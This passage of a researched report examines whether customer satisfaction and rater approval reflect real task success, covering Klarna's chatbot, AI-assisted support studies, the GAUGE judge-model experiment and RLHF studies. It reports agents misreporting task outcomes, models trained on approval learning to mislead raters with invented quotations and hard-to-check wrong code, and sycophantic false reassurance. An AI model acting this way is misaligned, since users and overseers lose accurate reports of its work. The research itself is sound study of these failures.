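All of these figures come from Klarna, and its supplier, OpenAI, repeated them. OpenAI doesn't say on its page how many customers answered the survey or whether the assistant and the staff handled comparable requests.

Comparisons of customer satisfaction between an AI assistant and human staff could be misleading if the two handle different mixes of requests. Suppose staff satisfy 90% of customers with simple requests and 60% of those with hard ones. The assistant then takes over most of the simple requests, leaving staff with two hard requests for every simple one, so their average falls to 70%. If the assistant handles only simple requests and satisfies 70% of its customers, the company can truthfully report equal satisfaction rates, even though staff would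 have satisfied 90% of the assistant's customers.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was again recruiting people for customer service. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He said customers should always be able to reach a human, and that Klarna was testing a system in which staff log in remotely when they choose, like Uber drivers. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, treated this as a reversal. Less than two weeks later, March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, reported that Siemiatkowski had clarified his comments and that the company was keeping its AI.

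Klarna later reported larger savings. According to the trade publication CX Dive, Siemiatkowski told investors on the third-quarter 2025 earnings call that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. These figures also come from the company. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI.

Siemiatkowski's remark fits the pattern of a satisfied operator whose customers go without help, since the company judged the service largely by its cost. But he didn't say which measure of quality had fallen or by how much, and "lower quality" could cover slow or impersonal service as well as unsolved problems. The 2024 satisfaction figures may have been accurate for the requests the assistant handled in its first month.

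Klarna has since broadened its plans for AI. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), a November 17 press release, announced a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reported that only a small group of early users had access. The same month, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) listed Klarna among companies rehiring staff after AI fell short of their expectations. The new product shows that Klarna still believes in the technology, though the rehiring suggests that the company found limits. Outsiders cannot tell from either development how many customers' problems Klarna's service chatbot solves.

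Surveys by companies that sell AI or advice about it don't settle the question either. Ivanova cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return. IBM has a commercial interest in the subject, and a project can meet or miss its financial target regardless of whether it helps customers. Even a large customer survey would mainly measure what people say about chatbots, since customers who received wrong information may not know it was wrong.

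### When resolution and satisfaction agreed

Studies of AI that helps human support staff offer much better evidence, because researchers could compare the same measures with and without the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 support workers at a large American company that sells software to small businesses. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Workers could edit or ignore its suggestions, which customers never saw directly.

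The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and 1,636 workers eventually received it. The researchers compared how each worker's results changed after getting the tool with changes over the same months among workers who didn't have it.

| Measure | Average before AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
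| Average handle time | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Net promoter score | 80 | −0.12, effectively no change |

Problems solved per hour rose by 15%, and faster work can account for nearly all of the increase. At the old resolution rate, a worker who handles 2.77 chats an hour solves about 2.27 problems, 0.30 more than before. Customers were about as likely as before to get a solution and about as satisfied with the worker, so the company's measures were consistent with each other. Among the most skilled workers, resolution and satisfaction both fell slightly.

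Several features of the company and the tool probably helped, although the study didn't test them separately. The company tracked resolution rate and net promoter score alongside handle time, so a worker who hurried customers away without an answer would have looked faster but risked worse scores on the other two. Bonuses, which managers estimated at 20% to 40% of pay, depended on targets for both speed and results, such as chats per hour and resolution rate. The tool's developer had trained it on conversations labelled with their outcomes, including whether the problem was resolved, and gave extra weight to those of top performers. The tool made no suggestion when it lacked enough training data on a topic. Workers followed only 38% of the suggestions they got, which left them plenty of chances to reject bad ones.

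Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model to score how positive customers' messages were, from −1 to 1. With the AI tool, the average rose by 0.18, or half a standard deviation, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25% from about 6% of chats. The developer had trained the tool to favour empathetic replies, which may be why customers were friendlier. This benefited the staff, who often deal with abuse. But a company that judged the tool by the tone of its chats would have seen a large improvement, even though its survey scores and resolution rate barely improved.

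The company calculated the resolution rate with an algorithm that used the text of the chat and any later contacts from the customer. Friendlier messages might therefore have influenced the rate, so it isn't a fully verifiable outcome.

### When ratings rose and repeat contacts did not

An Alibaba experiment found a gap between customers' ratings and whether their problems were resolved. Ni and colleagues studied 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job, who handled about 2.56 million chats over four weeks in early 2024. A randomly chosen 2,895 received an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Customers left about 390,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, and Alibaba also recorded which customers returned with the same issue within three days.

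The table shows the effect of giving workers the assistant, whether or not they used it. Ni and colleagues grouped the workers into fifths by the ratings they had received before the experiment. Customers who gave a 1 or a 2 count as dissatisfied.

| Workers, by earlier ratings | Average rating | Share of raters dissatisfied | Customers returning within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.04 | −1.2 points | No significant change |
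| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | −21.5 points | No significant change |
| Second fifth | +0.19 | −5.1 points | No significant change |
| Third fifth | +0.08 | −2.1 points | No significant change |
| Fourth fifth | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 | +7.0 points | +0.9 points |

The average effect on ratings is small partly because workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would raise ratings by 0.18 points and cut dissatisfaction by 5.4 percentage points. Even then, they find no significant effect on how many customers came back.

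The study's explanation is that the assistant changed the conversation but not what workers could offer, since Alibaba's rules on refunds and exchanges stayed the same. Workers identified the problem about 8% faster, and those who used the suggestions also replied sooner. Their customers wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures. Customers may well have rated the service higher because it was easier to use. That is a real improvement, but an operator would be wrong to conclude from the higher ratings that more problems were being solved.

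The lowest-rated workers show the widest gap, with ratings up by 0.81 points and no significant change in repeat contacts. Some of that rise could be chance, since people who have an unusually bad month tend to do better in the next one. The effect is about twenty times the average, which is a reason to suspect this. Chance could also have lowered the best workers' ratings, but their repeat contacts rose as well. Alibaba's staff handle several chats at once, and the top workers who used the assistant spent more time away from each chat and replied more slowly later in the chat. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted a routine that had worked well.

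Neither study found that AI significantly raised the share of problems solved on average. Satisfaction also stayed flat at the American software company but rose at Alibaba, so the measures diverged only at Alibaba. Repeat contacts are an imperfect measure of whether problems were solved, since a customer who gives up doesn't return. If the assistant solved more problems but also encouraged more of the unhelped customers to try again, the number of repeat contacts could stay the same.

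Both studies compare averages for each worker, monthly at the software company and daily at Alibaba. Those averages can't show whether the customers who gave good ratings were the ones whose problems got solved. That requires checking each conversation against its outcome, as the GAUGE experiment did with simulated customers.

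## A test of satisfaction against outcomes in simulated customer service

Many developers test a new version of a customer-service agent on customers played by a language model before any real customer uses it. A *judge model* (a language model that scores another's output) rates the conversations, and the developer releases the version with the higher score. Developers usually check the judge by comparing its scores with human satisfaction ratings. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon compared both the scores and the ratings with whether the agent had done the task.

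### How the experiment worked

The tasks came from τ²-bench, the successor to the τ-bench test of airline and retail agents. Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, describe it as a set of verifiable tasks in which an agent has to work with a simulated user. Bodhwani and colleagues used its 114 retail and 50 airline tasks. Each conversation went through four steps:

1. A language model playing the customer received the facts of a request, such as an order to change. In the conversations that people later rated, it also had one of six personalities, such as impatient, anxious or terse.
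2. The agent talked to the customer and used software tools to look up and change records.
3. A program checked the final database, as in τ-bench. For airline tasks, it also checked that the agent had given the customer the required information. For retail tasks, a language model checked further requirements, but its verdict changed the result in only 4.5% of conversations.
4. People or judge models scored the conversation from 1 to 7. A score of 5 or more counted as satisfied.

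The researchers tested 25 agents, built from models by six companies, in about 3,700 conversations. They also ran 720 separate conversations with 12 versions of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, including four versions they had deliberately hampered.

Three people each rated 150 conversations from the second group. They saw only the messages a customer would have seen and didn't know which version they were reading or whether the task had succeeded. They were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". The three agreed closely, so careless rating is unlikely to explain the results.

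### Satisfaction and success in 150 conversations

| | Task succeeded | Task failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated satisfactory | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| Not rated satisfactory | 47 | 63 | 110 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

Of the 40 conversations that satisfied raters, 23 had failed, a satisfied-but-failed rate of 57.5%. The base failure rate was almost the same, at 86 out of 150, or 57.3%. Raters approved of 27% of the failed conversations and 27% of the successful ones, so a good rating did not help predict whether the agent had done the task. The close match is partly luck. With only 40 satisfied conversations, the true satisfied-but-failed rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 72%.

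Across the whole seven-point scale, the correlation between satisfaction and success was also weak (−0.147) and not statistically different from zero. It may be slightly negative because the correct outcome in these tasks is sometimes a refusal, which is unpleasant to read. The raters also scored respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return. For each of these measures, between 56% and 64% of the conversations with high scores had failed.

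In one failed conversation, a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple, small, V-neck shirt. The agent confirmed his identity, listed the options and reported that both changes were complete. It had made 12 of the 13 required tool calls correctly but left one of the orders unchanged. The raters gave the conversation an average of 5.5 out of 7.

### Judges with and without the tool calls

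Bodhwani and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge in two ways. They gave the *full-record judge* the customer's task and the agent's tool calls, and told it to prioritize company policy and resolving the request. They gave the *chat-only judge* only the visible messages, and told it to rate how the conversation felt to an ordinary shopper.

| Conversations | Who rated them | Failed, among those rated satisfactory | Base failure rate | Ratio |
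|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 rated by people | Human raters | 57.5% | 57.3% | 1.00 |
| 150 rated by people | Chat-only judge | 59.5% | 57.3% | 1.04 |
| 150 rated by people | Full-record judge | 47.6% | 57.3% | 0.83 |
| 25 agents | Chat-only judge | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.81 |
| 25 agents | Full-record judge | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.50 |

Across the 25 agents, the risk of failure fell from 40.2% to 20.0% when the full-record judge approved. The study mainly contrasts this result with the human ratings, but the two come from different conversations. On the 150 conversations that people rated, the judge did better than the people by a much smaller margin.

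The researchers conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it gets, not on how capable the model is. Their comparison can't fully establish this, because the two judges had different instructions as well as different evidence. Access to the tool calls also wasn't always enough, since the full-record judge gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7.

### Agents made worse on purpose

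The four hampered versions used the same model, instructions and tools as the others. They differed only in settings that a company might get wrong by accident. One version had to stop after six steps, which is too few to identify a customer, find an order, change it and confirm the change. The other three had very low limits on the length of each message, and two had a further restriction.

| Version | Tasks completed | Human rating | Chat-only judge | Full-record judge |
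|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal settings (3 versions) | 66% | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Six-step limit | 0% | 4.6 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Short messages (3 versions) | 7% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| All four hampered versions | 5% | 3.3 | 4.1 | 2.3 |

Success fell from 66% to 5%, while the average human rating fell by half a point. Average satisfaction was nearly flat, as Bodhwani and colleagues say, but ratings differed greatly between versions. People rated the three short-message versions lowest of all 12, probably because messages that break off are easy to notice. The six-step version got the second-highest rating even though it completed no tasks. Each of its messages looked helpful, but the conversation ended before the agent had done anything.

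### Ranking 25 agents and choosing between two

The full-record judge ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Yet when two agents had success rates within ten percentage points of each other, it gave the worse one the higher score 31% of the time. Both results can hold because rank correlation barely registers mistakes between neighbours:

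rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. Suppose a judge ranking 25 agents swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on. It puts 12 neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, but each swapped agent moves only one place, so Σd² is 24 and the correlation is still 0.99.

The agents' success rates ranged from 28% to 87%, so most comparisons were easy. The judge chose the worse agent in only two of the 211 pairs whose rates differed by at least ten percentage points, but in 27 of the 87 closer pairs. For example, it gave GPT-5.4 at one setting an average score of 5.51 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average of 4.96, although GPT-5.4 completed 74% of its tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 81%. A developer deciding whether to release a slightly changed version of an agent usually faces a close comparison.

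Some of the 27 apparent errors may not be real, because most of the success rates have a standard error of three or four points, so the benchmark can't reliably order agents that are only a few points apart. The 31% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.6% to 50%. Bodhwani and colleagues argue that unreliable success rates can't be the whole explanation, because the five scoring methods rarely all failed on the same pair.

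Averaging four judges' scores left the number of errors at 27. Letting the judge leave a pair unranked when the scores were too close lowered its error rate to 14.8%, but it then ranked fewer than half of the close pairs.

### Objections to the experiment

**The customers were simulated.** Zhou and colleagues had real people play the customer in τ-bench and found that simulated customers gave more information at once and were less likely to push back when the agent made a mistake. A failed conversation with a real customer might therefore look less pleasant than one with a simulated customer. Bodhwani and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on retail tasks with GPT-5.4 playing the customer instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among conversations that the chat-only judge rated satisfactory, 69.8% failed with GPT-5.4 as the customer and 52.9% failed with Claude.

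Both failure rates are far above the paper's target of 20%. But tasks overall failed 79% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 68% with Claude, so those with a good score failed less often, by about 9 and 15 percentage points respectively. The judge's impression of satisfaction therefore carried some information about success on these tasks.

The raters weren't the customers and never learned what happened, and their instructions asked how the service felt. The man with the T-shirt orders would eventually have received the wrong shirt, and he might then have changed his rating. The raters' scores are most like responses to a survey sent as soon as a chat ends, before the customer can check anything.

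The mix of conversations was artificial, because the researchers used a stratified sample, with set numbers from different groups, and four of the 12 versions they drew on were hampered. The 57.5% therefore doesn't estimate how often a real company's satisfied customers have been failed. Raters also approved of the same share of failures as of successes, and this finding is more general because it doesn't depend on how many failures are in the sample. But it might not hold without the six-step version, whose failures were unusually pleasant to read.

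Among the satisfied conversations, 24.1% of the retail tasks had failed, compared with 62.1% of the airline tasks. Airline tasks may have failed more often overall, so these rates don't show that satisfaction was more informative in retail. Neither figure can be assumed to hold for another business.

The database check can be wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 results from four benchmarks, including τ²-bench's retail tasks, and disagreed with the official verdict in 18.5% of them. If the same share of verdicts in the 150 conversations were wrong at random, any true correlation between satisfaction and success would shrink by a little over a third. A strong relationship could look weaker but would still be visible. Systematic errors, such as failing agents for acceptable but unexpected solutions, would be more serious, because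 some of the satisfied raters would then have been right.

The researchers also looked for the gap in mathematics tutoring conversations from *SimulatorArena*, in which real people rated their own tutor. Of the 31 conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 (38.7%) had reached a wrong answer. This answers the objections about simulated customers and outside raters, and it confirms that people can be very satisfied with a wrong answer. Their ratings may still have been informative, depending on the overall failure rate. Between 12 and 31 of the 50 graded conversations were wrong (24% to 62%), and at the top of that range, a high rating would have been quite a useful sign of success.

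### When users learn the outcome

In *PersonaCUABench*, simulated users often stopped believing a failed task was done once they saw the website. Li and colleagues also measured how seeing the website changed the users' satisfaction. Nine models performed 74 tasks for users with 44 different profiles. Each user rated the agent from 1 to 5 after its report. For tasks that changed something on a website, the user rated the agent again after seeing the change.

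Users rated failed tasks 3.55 on average before seeing the website and 2.39 when they rated them again afterwards. In a random pair of one successful and one failed run, the successful run had the higher first rating 62% of the time and the higher second rating 76% of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. Part of the improvement is artificial, because the second rating also penalised agents that had stopped when the user asked them to.

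Misleading reports had made users more likely to think a task was done, and users who received them were also more satisfied. In the same runs, the average satisfaction rating was 3.47 when the agent misreported the outcome and 3.13 when its report was accurate. The agents weren't randomly assigned to misreport, so the tasks may have differed in other ways too.

When the agent met every requirement, simulated users with a profile gave it the top rating 62.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for users who had no profile and made the request in the benchmark's original wording. Two human annotators also rated a sample drawn from all the runs. Each gave the same rating as the simulated user only about 37% of the time, though they were usually within one point.

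For *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) recruited 776 people to each talk to one of seven voice assistant models for up to ten minutes and rate it from 1 to 6. About 40% of the conversations involved a task, such as booking a flight or sending a message, in a simulated system where software could check each step. In those conversations, a model's average satisfaction rating correlated strongly with the average share of steps it completed (r = 0.87).

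These participants knew much more about the outcome than the raters in GAUGE did. A panel on the screen showed which steps the assistant had completed, and participants who succeeded earned an extra dollar. Their satisfaction might have followed success less closely without the panel or the money.

Users were not always more satisfied with the model that completed more steps. GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview completed 55.7% of the steps and Qwen3-Omni 36.6%, but users were slightly more satisfied with Qwen3-Omni (3.73 against 3.52). Gan and colleagues suggest that the quality of the conversation also matters. Across all the study's conversations, users of GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview complained unusually often about glitches and a voice that kept changing.

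### Why averages can agree when single conversations do not

The r = 0.87 compares seven averages, one for each model, while the −0.147 in GAUGE compares 150 single conversations. The two figures could differ even if people judged conversations in exactly the same way in both studies. Suppose two agents each handle 100 conversations, and customers like the better agent more but can't tell which of its conversations failed:

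| | Tasks completed | Satisfied customers | Satisfied but failed | Base failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 80 | 16 of 80 (20%) | 20% |
| Agent B | 40 | 40 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 60% |
| Both | 120 | 120 | 40 of 120 (33%) | 40% |

Average satisfaction matches the success rate perfectly, so a company could choose correctly between A and B from the ratings alone. But once it uses A, the ratings can't help it find the 20 customers whose tasks failed, because tasks fail as often for satisfied customers as for everyone else.

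Pooling both agents' conversations makes the ratings look slightly informative, because satisfied customers are more likely to have talked to the better agent. The failure rate falls from 40% overall to 33% among satisfied customers. The chat-only judge's result for the 25 agents was almost the same, at 40.2% and 32.7%, so its small advantage could come entirely from differences between agents.

Averaging also removes chance variation. One customer is in a bad mood and another has an unusually hard request, but these differences largely cancel out over many conversations. Let b be the share of the variation, in both satisfaction and success, that comes from differences between models. If the models' true averages match perfectly and nothing else connects the two measures, then with n conversations per model:

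correlation between averages = b / (b + (1 − b)/n)

With b = 0.1, the formula gives a correlation of 0.10 for single conversations (n = 1) and 0.82 for n = 41, which is about how many conversations with checkable tasks Gan and colleagues had for each model. The second figure is close to their 0.87, even though the formula assumes that users can't tell which of a model's conversations succeeded. The value of b is realistic, because their published standard errors imply that differences between models made up roughly a tenth of the variation in task progress and a fifth of the variation in satisfaction.

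The participants could probably tell to some extent, given the panel on their screens, but a correlation between averages can't show it. Averaging raised the correlations even among their own ratings. Overall satisfaction correlated with the other four ratings, such as naturalness and task effectiveness, at 0.63 to 0.78 for single conversations and at 0.95 to 0.98 for averages per model.

The pattern also appears in the results of Li and colleagues. Across the nine models, task completion and satisfaction, averaged over the four groups of users, correlated at about 0.95. Across single runs on information tasks, satisfaction and the task score correlated at 0.59.

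Average satisfaction can be a reasonable guide for choosing between models whose success rates differ widely. When two agents' success rates were at least ten points apart, even the chat-only judge in GAUGE chose the worse agent only 10.4% of the time.

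## Human raters and language models trained on their judgements

People rated the customer-service conversations in GAUGE after the agents had finished, so their ratings couldn't change how the agents behaved. In RLHF, developers use people's judgements to change the model, so training can reinforce whatever misleads them. Wen and colleagues ran the first direct test of this with real people. They trained models on a stand-in for human approval, had people judge outputs from before and after the training, and compared those judgements with the correct answers.

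Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would learn to mislead people when nobody intended it. Other researchers had already produced misleading models by instructing or training them to mislead. Researchers also knew that models can exploit flaws in a training signal, but people could usually see that the results were bad. One summarising model, for example, scored well on an automatic measure but wrote barely readable summaries.

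### Three rewards

A reward is the score that training tries to raise. The experiment distinguishes three:

- *True correctness* is what the developer wants, such as a program that works.
- *Human judgement* is the verdict of one person with limited time.
- The *training proxy* is an automatic score that stands in for human judgement, usually from a reward model.

Training optimizes only for the proxy's score. If the score rises because more outputs are correct, human ratings should rise too. But the score can also rise because the model has learned to produce incorrect outputs that the proxy rates highly. If people don't make the same mistake as the proxy, they reject these outputs and the developer notices the problem. If they do, approval rises and the developer concludes that the model has improved.

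### Reading passages and checking programs

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had determined the right answer. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

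Wen and colleagues used Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. Both models have 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small. The researchers first trained each model to imitate good answers, then applied reinforcement learning with one of three proxies:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY passages.
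- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

The researchers chose the programming proxy after watching how people checked code. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The proxy's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. True correctness had a weaker correlation with human verdicts, at 0.49.

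The raters were more careful than many who supply training data. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then kept 35 for reading and 10 for programming after a practice round that excluded careless or dishonest workers. Raters had 3 minutes to judge an answer and 10 minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on an answer and $1.50 for any other verdict. For programs, they earned from $1 for a confident mistake to $9 for a confident correct verdict. Raters didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

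### Approval rose without correctness

| Task and proxy | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Rater false positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

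Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues compared false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, to keep the comparison fair. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The approval and error figures together show where the extra approvals went. Approving a wrong output adds to both approval and error, while approving a correct one adds to approval and reduces error. If correctness stayed exactly the same, the changes per 100 outputs were roughly these:

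| Task and proxy | Extra approvals of wrong outputs | Extra approvals of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 8 | 1 |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 11 | −5 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14 | 0 |

Almost none of the gain in approval came from raters recognising more of the correct outputs.

Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the proxy, so a few gullible or lazy raters can't explain the results. Raters also worked slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

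### How the wrong answers persuaded people

The reading model invented evidence before and after training, but its inventions were more convincing afterwards. One question was about how redirecting money towards open-access journals would affect publishing. The trained model chose the wrong answer and supported it with made-up quotations that gave figures for the benefit to national economies. A rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which raters noticed. After training, it argued consistently for one answer and made subtler logical errors.

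After training, the programming model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, while its wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test. For one problem, the program from before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the one from after training passed only 26.8%. Raters could easily find the mistake in the earlier program because the faulty step was in a clearly separate function. The later program was a tangle of nested loops, so raters relied on their own tests, all of which it passed. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

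Some of the rise in false positives for programming may be less troubling, because a wrong program that handles simple inputs correctly is both closer to being right and harder to catch than one that fails on everything. In another of the published examples, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original passed none. Such a program is partly an improvement, but it still doesn't do what the user asked.

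Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs automatically, by training a classifier on the model's internal activity. The method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model they were studying.

### Training on correct answers instead

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues replaced the proxies with true correctness, rewarding the reading model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. People then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the proxies.

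This control isolates the choice of reward. Reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make wrong outputs more convincing, and the training method improved correctness when the reward depended on it. The control also produced the opposite gap, because people didn't fully recognise the improvement. In the reading task, the reward ignored the quality of the argument, so the model often gave a right answer with a poor explanation, and raters said they were unsure. An operator who chose between these models by approval could reject the more accurate one.

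### A challenge to the reading results

The experiment's main claim is that ordinary RLHF produced the misleading outputs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the reward models never received the passage that the question was about, and that the code cut the reading model's input to the first 482 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reading model could therefore seldom work out the answer, and the reward model could only score arguments on how good they sounded.

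Chandna and colleagues first ran the original code with the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which the proxy score rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from below 50% to above 70% during training.

They attribute the original pattern, in which the proxy rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests doesn't support that. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the pattern didn't return, so the newer model or the different prompt must also have mattered. They didn't repeat the human ratings, the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment.

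According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had left the information out deliberately, since real raters can't read everything either. This reply has some merit, because a 5,000-token passage takes well over ten minutes to read and the raters had three. But a rater can look up a quotation in the passage, while these reward models had no way to tell a real quotation from an invented one.

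The control experiment suggests that shortened passages alone don't make a model persuasive, since persuasion became much more common only when the reward favoured convincing arguments. But it doesn't resolve the dispute, because it compares a perfect reward with a very poor one, and a typical reward model is somewhere in between. The reading results are good evidence that people given three minutes will accept invented evidence, but they don't reliably show how much ordinary RLHF increases the problem.

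The programming results are less affected. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect. More seriously, the researchers built the proxy themselves from what they had seen raters do, so a model trained on it was likely to pass the kind of tests that raters write. In both tasks, the models were also old and small by today's standards, and raters could only accept or reject an output.

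### Later experiments in a simulated shop

Two later studies found a similar divergence, although the raters were simulated. For *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), small Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters advised customers on which of three products to buy. The assistant could see a table of each product's features and the customer couldn't. A larger language model played the customer, made a choice and judged the service. The researchers scored each choice like this:

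- buying nothing: 0
- buying a product that lacks the required feature: −1
- buying a suitable product: the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who pays $500 for a suitable television when another costs $400 scores 0.8. As training on the ratings continued, satisfaction rose steadily and the average score fell below zero, meaning that customers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. One assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two of the televisions had one, when none did. When the simulated customers gave their ratings after learning how their purchases had turned out, training raised both satisfaction and the score.

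Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, then examined what the trained assistants told customers about the cheapest product, because customers would be happiest to hear that this product had the feature they wanted. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter assistant said it had the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
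| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, a positive answer from the assistant was a useful sign that the product had the feature. After training, the assistant answered positively most of the time, regardless of what its information showed, and more than 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about the features to estimate which answers it treated as likely. They concluded that training had left this knowledge mostly intact, but that what the assistant told customers now depended less on it.

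These are large effects in a setting designed to reward false reassurance. On a broader set of 2,400 advice scenarios, the same training increased vague, empty, misleading and unsupported statements by roughly 8 to 10 points each. A language model gave the ratings, so the results don't show how well real people would have resisted. The successor studies also used small models, so the size of the effect in today's largest models is unknown.

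### Why raters approve of wrong answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive a model's outputs were and found that this distorted how many factual errors people perceived. They conclude that preference scores capture many kinds of error fairly well but give too little weight to factual accuracy. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive, which could make their errors harder to notice.

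Length can have a similar effect. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which wordiness led people to approve of flawed answers. They also cite a model that learned to write long answers of lower quality after being trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. A long answer may look thorough, and checking it takes more of the rater's limited time.

Raters can also favour answers that agree with the user. This contributes to *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested whether public reward models had learned this preference. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64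 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses got the higher average score.

A standard formula for RLHF shows what such a preference does to the model:

new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. Suppose a model originally agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and β is 1. If agreement scores one point more than correction, the rate rises to about 40%. If correction scores one point more, it falls to about 8%. Shapira and colleagues also generated several responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more responses increased agreement on prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it where correction scored higher. Correction had the higher average score on most prompts, so human ratings do contain information about the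 truth, but training on them does harm on the large minority of prompts where agreement scored higher.

A rater may prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares the mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that shared mistakes should have the strongest effect when people rate answers to their own questions, as they do on Chatbot Arena. If they are right, developers could reduce the bias by having someone other than the person who asked the question rate the answer.

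Some judgements may not express a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of ratings used for RLHF. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Random inconsistency would largely cancel out over many raters, but they found that this inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so a reward model would learn it as if it were a real preference.

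### Raters who see only part of what happened

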